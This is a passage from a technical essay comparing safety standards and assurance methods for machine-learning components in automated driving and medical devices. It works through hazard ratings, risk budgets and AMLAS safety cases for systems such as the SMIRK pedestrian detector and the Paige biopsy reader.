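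One way to avoid this problem is to limit what the system can do. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW assured its first system that lets the driver look away from the road, also explains how simpler systems do this. A driver could not control a lane-keeping system that suddenly steered with great force, so that hazard would need ASIL D. But engineers can cap the steering force with simple code that doesn't have to interpret the road. The driver can handle a gentler drift, so the remaining hazard typically drops to QM. A cap on SMIRK's braking would lower the rating of ghost braking in the same way, but the car would also brake less hard for real pedestrians.

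### Failures without a fault

ISO 26262 takes the intended behaviour as given and deals with departures from it. In an example from Werling and colleagues, if nobody wrote a requirement for the car to slow down on bad roads, hitting a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, so the analysis will not produce a safety measure for it. Engineers following the standard are also expected to fix any error they find, but a perception system will always make some errors.

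ISO 21448 fills this gap by covering the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns harm from a system that has not broken down but performs too poorly for the situation. Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn a weakness of the system into hazardous behaviour. For ghost braking, these might be objects that the network mistakes for a person, such as a traffic cone or a life-size advertisement. For a missed pedestrian, they might be low sun, dark clothing or someone crouching to tie a shoelace. Engineers can work down from the hazard through a tree of possible causes or up from each known weakness of the sensors and the model, and they add conditions they discover in driving data.

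Werling and colleagues know of no method that is sure to find every hazardous scenario. They make the task more manageable by leaving causes out of the first risk rating. For example, rain makes a late reaction more likely, but in their view it does not change the consequences of that reaction, so they consider rain later, when they study why the system might fail. Otherwise they would have to rate every hazard again for every kind of weather.

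Under ISO 21448, a hazard with a severity and a controllability above zero needs a closer look, however rare the situation is, so hazards that ISO 26262 labels QM can still require work. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm give the example of a driver assistance system that allows hands-off driving on motorways. The software mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway itself and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. The researchers rated this hazard S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM, and noted that it was not safety-relevant under ISO 26262 because the driver is responsible for activating the feature in the right place.

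That reasoning is weak, because the car has just indicated to the driver that this is the right place. The SOTIF analysis gave the same severity and controllability, but the next step was to assess the remaining risk. The team would compare this risk with an acceptance criterion, such as requiring the new function to be at least as safe as what it replaces. For the example, Abbaspour and colleagues assumed that the risk was too high and added a requirement that the car confirm its location with several different kinds of sensor.

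### From the vehicle to the model

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI. Engineers use it to turn requirements on the vehicle into requirements on the data, the model and the testing. They must be able to trace each safety requirement to the matching dataset requirement and back.

As a proof of concept, Abbaspour and colleagues derive requirements for the location check from general properties. For robustness, the model's accuracy must fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is off by five metres or the camera image is blurred. For reliability, it must classify the car's location correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours of operation. For fairness between settings, its accuracy must vary by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas and between wet and dry roads. Testers can check this only if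 the dataset contains enough examples of each setting, including wet rural roads. The model must also report its confidence at least five times a second. If that confidence falls below 0.80, the car must start alerting the driver and slowing down within 100 milliseconds.

At five classifications a second, the model makes 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors, while the other reliability limit allows one. The two limits are compatible only if the stricter one counts something other than individual errors, such as episodes in which the car misjudges its location. A test team would have to settle what that limit counts before it could say whether the model had passed.

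It is also unclear whether one false classification in ten hours is safe enough. Abbaspour and colleagues mention a possible target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, a car covers 1,000 kilometres in ten hours, so to meet that target, at most one false classification in a thousand could lead to an undesired event. They propose to estimate during validation how often false classifications lead to undesired events, and to tighten the requirements if the vehicle misses its target, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. This would catch more errors but also interrupt the driver more often.

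#### A case study on a car battery

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a neural network that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery from its voltage, current and temperature. The network is much simpler than a pedestrian detector. If its estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

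The researchers used ISO 26262 for the function as a whole and its conventional parts, and ISO/PAS 8800 for the AI system and the trained model inside it. They did not need ISO 21448 because the function has no complex sensors such as cameras. Their design puts a simple monitor around the network, made of ordinary code that checks the voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate. Engineers can then place the strictest requirements on code they can inspect, but only for failures the monitor can catch. The model remains partly responsible for other failures, so the researchers went through ISO 26262's list of sensor failures and assigned the safety measures for them to either the monitor or the model.

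They then tested the model by forcing single bits in its input to stay at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge of the battery. Faults in the voltage reading distorted the estimates most and faults in the temperature reading least, even though bits stuck at 0 had changed the temperature data more than the other inputs. The size of the input error alone was therefore a poor guide to its effect on the estimates. The effect also depended on the state of the battery, as one stuck bit in the voltage reading mattered only when the charge was below about 44%.

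The case study is more useful as an example of how to divide the work than as evidence that this estimator is safe. The training data covered only six discharge cycles, although the main danger arises during charging, and the researchers have not yet evaluated the monitor. The design may also be hard to copy, because simple code can detect an overheated battery but not a pedestrian in an image.

#### The missing step

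Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 begins too late, because it assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. ISO 21448 calls for that step but is vague about how to do it. They also point out that ISO/PAS 8800 lists the same methods for models at every integrity level, from ASIL A to ASIL D.

Their own method starts with a risk budget, which they illustrate with made-up numbers. An automated car in a motorway traffic jam follows another car, which steers around a vehicle stopped partly in the lane. Fleet data suggest that this happens once every 50 hours. If the automated car never reacted, it would always crash, and one crash in ten would be fatal, which would mean one death every 500 hours. The budget for this scenario is one death per billion hours, so the system may fail to react in at most one encounter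 in two million. Under ISO 26262, the scenario's ratings are S3, E2 and C3, which give ASIL B. The ghost braking example above also came out as ASIL B, so the ASIL gives little information about the performance a model needs.

No single sensor is likely to be that reliable. Werling and colleagues therefore propose separate camera, radar and lidar channels, with emergency braking when at least two of them detect the obstacle. If the channels miss it with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>3</sub>, and their misses are independent, the system fails with probability

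*p* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> − 2*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub>.

With three equally good channels, each could miss about one obstacle in 2,450 and the system would still meet the target of one in two million. ISO/PAS 8800 needs this kind of figure as its starting point. However, the figure depends heavily on the channels failing independently. The camera and the lidar could both miss an oddly shaped trailer, for example, and then the real failure rate would be much higher than the formula predicts.

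Some hazards do not lead to a requirement. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree will fall between the automated car and the car ahead about six times in a billion hours, and they accept this risk without a safety measure. In another example, an automatic lane change would need an unrealistically low failure rate, so the team removes the feature.

The criticism is fair for systems that let the driver look away, but it matters less for driver assistance, as Werling and colleagues acknowledge. When the driver can correct most mistakes, the maker can set a failure rate for the whole vehicle, such as one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, and check it in road tests without dividing it among components.

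### Estimating the risk to a patient

Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, manufacturers estimate the severity and probability of each harm. They often calculate the probability as P1 × P2, where P1 is the chance that a hazardous situation arises, meaning that someone is exposed to the hazard, and P2 is the chance that this situation leads to harm.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the calculation works for a tool like the Paige software. Suppose 100,000 men have biopsies and half have cancer. The software labels every slide benign for 2% of the men with cancer, which is 1,000 patients. In one-tenth of these cases, the pathologist would have found the cancer without the software but accepts its result. That leaves 100 men with a false all-clear, so P1 is 0.001. If the delay seriously harms one in 20 of them, P2 is 0.05, and the probability of harm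 is 0.00005, or five men in 100,000.

The maker then looks up this probability and the severity in a matrix. Walker's *Improving Medical Risk Management Using Automotive Standards* reproduces a typical one, with five levels of severity from "negligible" to "catastrophic" and five of probability from "improbable" to "frequent". On a commonly used scale, a probability from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 is "occasional". In Walker's matrix, the risk of an occasional harm must be reduced where possible if the harm is "serious", and is unacceptable if the harm is "critical". A cancer that spreads because of a late diagnosis is at least critical, so the maker has to reduce the risk.

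One option is to require a second read, in which pathologists make their own diagnosis before considering the software's result. If they then wrongly accept that result in one case in 100 rather than one in ten, the probability of harm falls to five in a million. Under the matrix, this probability is "remote", but because the harm is critical, the maker should still reduce the risk further where possible, then weigh what remains against the benefit to patients.

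The same arithmetic can produce a requirement on the model. To bring the probability of harm down to one in 100,000, the software must miss cancer in no more than 0.4% of the men who have it if there is no second read, or 4% if there is. This tenfold difference depends on an assumed rate at which pathologists accept wrong results. The maker can measure the software's miss rate on stored slides. It is much harder to find out the pathologists' rate, or how often a late diagnosis will do lasting harm.

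ISO 14971 lets each manufacturer decide what risk is acceptable, so two device makers could agree on every number and still reach different conclusions because their risk matrices differ. ISO 26262 has one table for the whole industry, although analysts can disagree about the ratings they put into it. Walker criticizes the medical standard for neither requiring quantitative evidence nor setting targets for acceptable risk. But a single table might not be much of an improvement, because medical devices range from thermometers to heart valves, and a risk that is tolerable in a treatment for a fatal disease would not be tolerable in a thermometer.

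#### Software classes

A related standard, IEC 62304, sets out how manufacturers should develop and maintain medical software. It divides software into three classes by the harm it could contribute to. Class A software either cannot contribute to a hazardous situation or can contribute only to one whose risk is acceptable. Class B software could contribute to a non-serious injury, and Class C software to a serious injury or death. A higher class requires more development tasks and documentation, much as a higher ASIL does, but it does not set how accurate a trained model has to be.

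Since the 2015 edition, makers assign the class after considering risk controls outside the software, which can include clinical procedures. They must assume that the software will fail. Without such controls, software that reads biopsies would seem to belong in Class C, because a missed cancer could kill. A maker could argue that the pathologist's own diagnosis makes the remaining risk acceptable, which would put the software in Class A. This classification would resemble the QM rating for SMIRK's missed pedestrians, since both depend on an attentive person.

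#### What ISO/TS 24971-2 adds for machine learning

In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, which gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning but adds no new process or requirements. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by a certification company, calls the ISO document's 15-row table of hazards its most useful part in practice. The rows cover problems such as poor data, overfitting and users who trust the output too much. Each row traces a sequence of events from the hazard to a possible harm and suggests ways to control the risk.

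Under the final draft, a sample of which appears in CEN's *Medical devices* (2026), the maker should also estimate a risk from severity alone when nobody can put a probability on it. That is more honest than inventing a probability, but the estimate would stay the same however well a second read worked, because a second read makes a missed cancer less likely to harm a patient without making the harm less severe.

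The draft suggests that testers look for demographic bias by submitting a patient's record twice, changing only the age or sex, and comparing the two diagnoses. A difference does not prove bias, because some diseases depend on age or sex. The draft also tells makers to consider "silent" failures, in which the device goes wrong without alerting the user, such as when a model labels a cancerous slide benign with high confidence.

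NSF's main criticism is that the document names risks but rarely explains how to measure them. For example, it tells makers to consider sample size and label reliability without saying how large the samples or how reliable the labels should be. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), the catalogue page for the specification, says that it does not apply to devices with large language models or generative AI. NSF finds this boundary hard to draw because some devices use a language model only to choose between a few fixed labels, and so behave much like the classifiers the document covers.

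### The driver's control and the clinician's check

Before designing any safety measures under ISO 26262, engineers score the driver's ability to prevent an accident. A favourable score reduces the work they have to do. ISO 14971 has no such score. A maker can rely on a clinician's check as a risk control, but has to verify that it is in place and that it works. The draft of ISO/TS 24971-2 lists human oversight among protective measures, which rank below safe design and above warnings and training. It suggests usability tests as one way to show that people do intervene.

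If SMIRK were a medical device, its developers would have to treat a missed pedestrian as a potentially fatal hazard and then provide evidence that drivers notice and brake in time. An analyst who rated the biopsy reader by the automotive method would give a missed cancer S3 for severity and E4 for exposure, since cancer is common among men who have biopsies. The ASIL would then depend on controllability, from B for C1 to D for C3. The analyst would have to rate controllability before anyone had watched a pathologist use the software.

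The medical approach seems better because it requires the maker to check an assumption about people. However, IEC 62304 lets the same assumption lower the software class, and a maker can include it in P1 without testing it properly. Experiments are needed to find out whether human checking works.

Engineers can make roughly the same assumption about every car because every driver has a brake pedal and a steering wheel and, with driver assistance, stays responsible throughout. A clinician's role, however, depends on the intended use. The Paige software can be a second or a concurrent read, so its maker can't give the pathologist one fixed score. This difference between the domains shrinks as cars take over more of the driving. Nobody is watching the road for an automated driving system, so many of its hazards are C3 and the maker has to control them through design.

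### Hazards along a care pathway

Many companies may supply a car's sensors, software and brakes, but the carmaker puts them together and can test the whole chain from the camera to the wheels. A biopsy result passes through a laboratory, a scanner, a hospital computer system, a pathologist and the doctor who decides on treatment. These are often in different organisations, and each can add a hazard that the software's maker cannot see. For example, an NHS hospital removed patients' identities from its slides, which made it possible to attach a result to the wrong patient.

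This makes the two probabilities in ISO 14971 harder to estimate. The maker knows most about how often the model misses a cancer, while the hospital knows most about how long a man with a negative result waits for his next test. If the hospital lengthened that wait, P2 would rise even though the software hadn't changed. The draft of ISO/TS 24971-2 recommends that the maker's risk team include people who know the clinical workflow and the computer systems where the device will run. That helps, but the team still can't know the habits of every future customer. A hospital therefore needs its own hazard analysis, like the one Jia and colleagues carried out for the NHS.

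Cars also depend on outside organisations, for instance for maps, but a car can often enforce its own conditions. For example, Abbaspour and colleagues derive a requirement that the car must download current map data at least every 24 hours. If it can't, it must not drive itself fully until it has an update or has checked its location against a suitable stored map. A biopsy reader has no comparable way to stop a hospital from postponing follow-up appointments.

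### Declining to answer and stopping safely

A diagnostic model can decline to give a result and refer the slide to a pathologist if the slide is out of focus or unlike anything in the training data. Where a pathologist reads every slide anyway, a referral adds almost no work.

A requirement on such a model needs to cover both the accuracy of its answers and how often it refers slides to a pathologist, because a model that refers nearly every slide could meet almost any accuracy target. Suppose a model misses 20 of 1,000 cancerous slides. The maker then sets it to refer the 50 it is least certain about, which include 15 of the 20. The miss rate on the rest falls from 2% to about 0.5%. Of the 20 errors, the five that remain are those the model was most confident about, so the pathologist gets no warning of them.

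In a moving car, it can be dangerous for a system to give no answer. For each serious failure, engineers therefore define a safe state, in which the vehicle no longer poses an unreasonable risk, and a fallback that brings the vehicle to that state. For a driver assistance system like SMIRK, the safe state can be to do nothing, because the driver is still driving, but an automated driving system has to do more. In the traffic-jam system that Werling and colleagues use as an example, the car first asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond within a set time, the car makes a controlled stop in its lane.

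After the system asks the driver to take over, it has to keep driving until they do. At 60 km/h, the car covers 83 metres in the five seconds that a driver might need to look up and take the wheel, and during that time it depends on the equipment that prompted the request. Separate sensor channels help because a working one can keep guiding the car after another has failed. A model that reads biopsies doesn't need this kind of backup because it can stop.

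The fallback can also be a hazard. Stopping in the lane is reasonable in a traffic jam, where the cars behind are already moving slowly, but on a fast motorway it could cause the kind of rear-end collision that makes ghost braking dangerous. A manufacturer therefore can't make a car safe just by programming it to stop whenever it is uncertain, whereas a diagnostic model can be much more cautious.

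### Attempts to use automotive methods in medicine

*Automotive and medical* (Kramer, 2013) compared ISO 26262 with the rules for medical devices soon after the standard appeared. It found that many activities coincide because they are common good practice, but that differences in philosophy and wording make it hard for people in the two industries to understand each other. For example, "controllability" and "risk control" sound alike but refer to different stages of the analysis.

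In 2020, Walker, a consultant, proposed using much of ISO 26262 for medical electrical equipment. His main criticism is that the medical standards treat parts such as software in isolation. He would give the whole device a class from A to C, modelled on the software classes in IEC 62304. The class would determine how rigorously engineers develop the device's hardware and software. For Classes B and C, he would also add controllability to the risk assessment.

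Walker's example is a medical treadmill that loses control of its speed. He scores it 10 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 10 for controllability, and multiplies these to get 300. Adding a second device that monitors the speed and brings the treadmill slowly to a halt lowers the controllability score to 2 and the total to 60. In ISO 26262, however, controllability describes what people can do before engineers add any safety measures. Walker's score improves because of a safety measure, not the patient's ability to step off, so he is using the automotive term while counting risk controls as medical risk analysis does.

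Multiplying scores also suggests more precision than they have. A fall from 300 to 60 doesn't mean that the treadmill is five times safer, because the numbers are only rankings. Walker did not test the proposal on a real product, and it would not cover the biopsy reader, because he limits it to equipment that transfers energy to a patient or measures energy from one. The treadmill is still a sensible place to try automotive methods, because it moves a person, can hurt them within seconds and has an obvious safe state. Diagnostic software has much less in common with a car, and Walker's proposals on hardware reliability would do little to prevent a model from missing cancer while every component is working properly.

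## Structured safety arguments: one method applied in both domains

Hazard analysis gives a maker requirements, and testing gives it results. A safety case is the argument that those results justify putting the product into use. In Britain, safety cases are mandatory in defence, nuclear power and the railways, as Jia and colleagues point out, and UN Regulation No. 185 will require one for automated driving. In England, the clinical safety standards for health IT call for one safety case from the maker (DCB0129) and another from the hospital that installs the product (DCB0160), whereas the buyer of a car has no such duty.

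Researchers at the University of York developed Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for building the safety case of an ML component in any industry. Engineers have since applied it to a car's emergency braking system and to software that recommends treatment for sepsis, which gives an unusual opportunity to compare the two domains using the same method.

### Drawing an argument

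Engineers in many industries draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which uses a different shape for each type of element in an argument. The example below, simplified from one that Paterson and colleagues use to explain AMLAS, is an argument that an automated car can detect stop signs well enough.

| Element | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | The detector meets its safety requirements on stop signs |
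| Context | Rounded rectangle | British roads, in the weather and light the car is designed for |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | The hazard analysis set the right requirements |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately about clear weather and fog |
| Sub-goal | Rectangle | The detector still meets its requirements in the thickest fog the car will drive in |
| Solution | Circle | Results of tests on foggy images |

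Arrows lead from the goal down through the strategy and sub-goals to the solutions, which refer to the evidence. A diamond under a goal means that the argument for it is unfinished.

An assessor can challenge this argument in several places. The test results might come only from light fog, in which case they don't support the sub-goal. The strategy might omit a condition, such as low sun. If the assumption is false, a detector that passes every test could still be dangerous. The drawing makes these weaknesses easier to find than in a long report, but it doesn't show how strong the evidence is, because the same circle can stand for ten test images or ten million.

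AMLAS supplies templates for structured safety arguments, with blanks for the details of a particular product. Templates save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS starts from the safety requirements for the whole system, which must come from an earlier hazard analysis. Each stage produces evidence and a filled-in template that explains that evidence.

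| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements on the system; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the ML component | Safety requirements on the component |
| 2. Requirements | Safety requirements on the component | Measurable requirements on the model, and a check that they are the right ones |
| 3. Data | Requirements on the model | Requirements on the data; separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification; a log of how the team made them |
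| 4. Learning | Requirements on the model; development and internal test data | A trained model, a log of design decisions and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The trained model, its requirements and the verification data | Test results and sometimes mathematical proofs |
| 6. Deployment | The verified model; descriptions of the system and its surroundings | A log of assumptions, a check of the hardware and software, and tests of the model inside the system |

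In the stop-sign example, the team first decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. It then works out how many signs the car will meet in that distance and how many camera frames will show each one. Paterson and colleagues end up with three requirements for the detector. It must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign, place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames.

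A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so this detector could meet the last figure and still report nearly 360 stop signs an hour that don't exist. It would be safe only if the braking software waited for several detections that agreed. This is why AMLAS begins with a description of the whole system.

The second stage turns these requirements into terms that ML engineers can measure. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), the original version of the method, gives an example from each domain. For a car that must locate pedestrians at a crossing, the box that the model draws around a pedestrian must contain the whole person and be no more than 10% larger than necessary. For a cancer screening system, the requirement is likely to set true positive and false positive rates, which depend on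 how well human experts do the same task and how closely a clinician will check the output. The car's requirement can be written from facts about the road and the camera, while the screening system's also needs facts about people that may differ between hospitals.

For the stop signs, the team chooses a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. Because one score could hide a poor result on any of the three, the team must also show that a model above the threshold meets all the original requirements. The model must meet the minimum in different levels of rain, fog, glare and daylight, and when the sign is partly hidden or damaged.

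At the data stage, the team checks that its images are relevant, complete, accurately labelled and balanced between classes. Completeness is difficult even here, because the conditions that Paterson and colleagues list give 1,728 combinations, and the team needs images of every one that could occur. In their example the images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that British roads don't have. It would also have to consider that Germans drive on the right, which changes where signs usually stand.

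The team then trains many models and picks one, weighing missed signs against false detections. Testers verify the chosen model on data not used in development. Balance matters less in this data, and the testers should look for realistic cases likely to cause trouble, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. For some models, they can also prove mathematically that changes below a certain size will not alter the result for any image in the set. These proofs don't yet work for many of the large networks used in industry, and a mathematically small change may not correspond to what a driver would call light fog.

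Deployment can invalidate some of this work. For example, the team may have to compress the model to run it on the car's computer, and then repeat the verification tests on that computer. If the team finds a problem at any stage, it goes back to an earlier one.

### SMIRK, the emergency brake

Borg and colleagues applied all six stages of AMLAS to SMIRK's pedestrian detector, and describe this as the first comprehensive use of the method independent of its developers. The two-year project produced the 34 documents, datasets and other items that AMLAS prescribes. The safety argument covers only driving in good weather on a road that is empty except for at most one pedestrian. They published nearly everything, including 185 gigabytes of images, so anyone can check the argument against the evidence.

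The images come from a systematic grid of scenarios. A simulated pedestrian crosses the road from either side at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, or walks along it towards or away from the car. This gives 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures, or 4,928 in total. Another 100 scenarios show spheres, cubes and other plain shapes that should not make the car brake. The car stands still in every scenario, so the effect of camera movement on the detector has to be measured in tests of the complete system.

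The team trained the model on two men and a woman, tested it on another man and woman, and verified it on a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. Using separate figures makes for a better test than mixing them, because the model can't pass by recognising a figure it has seen before. But it also means that the model learned only from adults, although the data requirements include fairness with respect to age. Success on the child would be encouraging, but the verification data contained only one simulated boy, in jeans and a sweatshirt.

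The argument is weakest where it moves from hazards to numerical requirements. Borg and colleagues took the 93% accuracy requirement from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then used a feasibility study and system tests to check that it suited SMIRK. Other limits came from earlier research on pedestrian detection. Nobody derived these figures from an acceptable rate of injuries, so the safety case provides stronger evidence that SMIRK meets its requirements than that the requirements are strict enough.

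SMIRK's pedestrian detector is allowed a false detection in at most 0.1% of images. In the four seconds before a collision, the camera takes 40 images. If errors were independent, a detector at that rate would wrongly identify an object as a pedestrian at least once in about 4% of such encounters, and one such error can be enough to start braking. The risk of ghost braking therefore depends heavily on the checks for unfamiliar images and impossible detections, which are meant to catch these errors.

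The project also shows that reviewing the argument can improve the product. Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements and the data plan, each reading alone before they met. They found two requirements missing, and the team then required SMIRK to detect pedestrians whatever their size or appearance. The team also used the overlap between the reviewers' findings to estimate how many problems they had all missed. For instance, if two people each find ten problems and five are the same, they have found 15 and there are probably about 20 in total.

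Borg and colleagues claim that their evidence for the ML component is sufficient. One of their main lessons is that a team must agree on the formula it uses to choose between trained models, because this formula determines how many false detections the team will accept to avoid missing a pedestrian. An engineer could make that choice in a line of code without realising it was a safety decision.

### The AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis

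Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors in intensive care treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI Clinician recommends doses of both. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to choose actions that lead to rewarded outcomes, such as a patient's survival. The correct doses for past patients are unknown, so there are no labels to learn from.

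AMLAS focuses mainly on supervised learning, but Festor and colleagues applied it to this system in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). According to Paterson and colleagues, the first two stages were the difficult part because both the illness and the setting are so uncertain. Clinicians, ML developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as an unsafe treatment and how the model's output could lead to one. An example might be withholding vasopressors from a patient whose blood pressure is dangerously low.

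Festor and colleagues defined four hazardous situations, based on expert opinion and published research, and looked for them in past intensive care records. In three of the four, the existing AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous treatments than the doctors had given, and in the fourth there was no statistically significant difference. The researchers then retrained the model with a reward changed to discourage unsafe choices. The new version was safer by their definitions, with no loss of performance on the records.

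This is a good example of a safety requirement changing how a model learns, which is more useful than discovering the problem in a final test. It is less convincing as evidence that patients would be safer. The researchers trained the model against the same definitions they used to judge it, so some improvement was expected. A penalty also only discourages an action, whereas a fixed limit on the dose would be a firmer safeguard. The doctors may also have had reasons, missing from the records, for giving treatment that appears hazardous, although the researchers chose their data to reduce this problem.

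In a simulator, the SMIRK team knows exactly where each pedestrian is, so it can tell whether the detector missed one. For sepsis, by contrast, even the definition of a dangerous error depends on clinical judgement, and a treatment that is dangerous for most patients may be right for a few.

### The prostate biopsy reader

Paterson and colleagues also count the safety case for the Paige software as an application of AMLAS. Jia and colleagues, who wrote the safety case, mention AMLAS only as related work for the development stage. They built their own method around how a hospital uses a finished product. Two of the seven authors have worked for Paige, and two others helped develop AMLAS.

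The team mapped the route of a biopsy from the patient to the final report and looked for ways the software's output could go wrong. For each flow of information, they asked what would happen if it were missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. The eight hazards they identified were missed cancers, false alarms, delays, a Gleason score that the pathologist disagrees with, a misplaced marker, and three faults in the tissue map, the overlay that shows which areas look cancerous. The map may mark too little of the tumour, mark healthy tissue as well, or mark only healthy tissue.

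Paterson and colleagues give a map that marks too little of the tumour as an example of a hazard that emerged in use and that the designers had not identified. The slide's label is right, but the software calculates the tumour's length from the map, so that figure would be too low. Doctors use the tumour's extent, among other things, to decide whether a patient can safely be monitored instead of treated.

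Jia and colleagues compared their hazards with those in Paige's development records. They describe this one as a more precise version of a general hazard already listed there, false grading or measurement of cancer, and rated it low in probability and minor in severity. They give real examples of four of the eight hazards, but not of this one. In one example, the software scored a cancer as Gleason 8 and the pathologist scored it as 7. In another, it flagged a benign slide from a man who had cancer elsewhere in his prostate, so his overall diagnosis was still correct. The case therefore shows that studying a product in its clinical setting can make a vague hazard specific enough to monitor, but not that anyone was harmed, or nearly harmed, by something the maker had never considered.

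The risk ratings are fragile too. The team rated false alarms as low in probability and "significant" in severity, which makes the overall risk moderate. A medium probability would make the risk major, and the team's own rules require every major risk to be reduced. "Low" means unlikely or rare, while "medium" means that something can happen but not frequently. Jia and colleagues had no data on how often the errors occurred, so the moderate rating depends on a choice between two rather similar descriptions.

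Their treatment of the pathologist is also inconsistent. They based probability on how often the software would be wrong, not how often a patient would be harmed, because they wanted to describe the software before any clinician stepped in. But when they rated severity, they treated a delay as negligible because a pathologist can report without the software.

In the GSN argument for the Paige software, the main goal is that the hospital has sufficient controls for the risks of deploying it. Below this are goals for missed cancers, false alarms, partly incorrect output and delays, and below those are claims about particular controls, such as testing and training. The lowest claims are all marked with a diamond, which means they are undeveloped, because the evidence has to come from the wider evaluation and the hospital's safety team. The published argument for a product that pathologists are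 using on real patients is therefore incomplete, while SMIRK, whose car exists only in a simulator, has a complete one.

Some of the missing evidence may now exist. Browning, Colling and colleagues have reported the project's clinical results from 1,613 cases, of which pathologists read 1,049 with the software's help. In the University of Oxford's announcement, Clare Verrill, who led that study and is an author of the safety case, calls the results "vital evidence" that the NHS can introduce such software safely. The results should help replace guesses with figures. But a hospital cannot work out from the number of changed diagnoses how often the tissue map leaves out part of a tumour, so it still has to collect data on each hazard separately.

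### What the NHS had to add

For *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) asked two manufacturers how AMLAS compared with what they already did. One makes software that acts as a second reader of mammograms. The other predicts which patients are likely to need unplanned hospital care, so that the company's staff can coach them. Each manufacturer took part in three one-hour workshops. The sample is small, and the paper's authors included staff of two health technology companies and one of the developers of AMLAS.

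Both manufacturers agreed to start from hazards in the whole system, but in practice they judged safety mostly by the model's performance. The second required an area under the curve above 0.80 and no false negatives for extreme events such as death. At 0.80, the model gives a patient who will have the event a higher risk than one who won't in four out of five such pairs. With that much overlap between the groups, the model could probably avoid all false negatives only by flagging a great many patients who were in no danger. Someone who knows the service has to judge whether its staff could cope with that many alerts, and what would happen to the patients who needed help.

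The two companies also raised practical objections. One warned that ML engineers might see safety as extra work that distracts from their main job. The same company thought hiding verification data from developers was sound but difficult, since good medical data are hard to get. Both felt that software should fill in most of the logs. These objections are reasonable, but a simulator like SMIRK's avoids the data shortage because it can generate as many new images as the team wants.

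The review led to NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in 2023, which makers are meant to read alongside AMLAS. The guidance adds five things that AMLAS leaves out or covers too briefly.

- **Clinicians at named stages.** They should help describe the care pathway, define the scope, write requirements, judge the data, test the installed system and describe how people will use it. NHS Digital does not list them for model learning or verification, though it leaves room for judgement. SMIRK's developers learned that choosing a model means trading one kind of error against another, so a clinician would be useful there too.
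- **Requirements that resist measurement.** NHS Digital calls these soft constraints and gives trust as an example. Makers should decide early what they mean by such a word and how they will tell whether the product satisfies it, which may be largely a matter of judgement. They can then add the requirement to the second stage, beside accuracy and robustness.
- **Bias.** Records from the very hospital that will use a model can still be biased, because they reflect past equipment, procedures and patients. AMLAS asks whether data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, but never mentions bias by name. NHS Digital wants makers to consider it under all four headings.
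- **Drift.** The workshops could not settle which of those four headings covered data that change after release. NHS Digital instead recommends a separate requirement on drift in the second stage, which the maker satisfies at deployment. When a model meets unfamiliar data, it should still be able to make a prediction or give a warning.
- **Divided duties.** The maker and the hospital should agree who will monitor the software, who will approve changes and what will happen if it fails. If a maker claims that it can do all this without the hospital, someone should ask for proof.

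Several of these would also be sensible in a car. Cameras age, cities change their road signs, and a pedestrian detector can work less well for some people than for others. But a carmaker can usually act on such a problem itself, while a maker of diagnostic software depends on the hospital. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of models that predict deaths among patients admitted to intensive care with COVID-19. Their results depend strongly on whom a hospital admits, which depends on how many beds are free, so a model could become less reliable as the hospital fills up.

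### Explanations as evidence

Engineers who can't read a model's logic can still try to find out which inputs influenced its result. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) tested how far this helps a safety case, using a model that predicts whether a patient in intensive care is ready to come off a ventilator. Removing the ventilator too early can leave the patient unable to breathe, and waiting too long is also risky.

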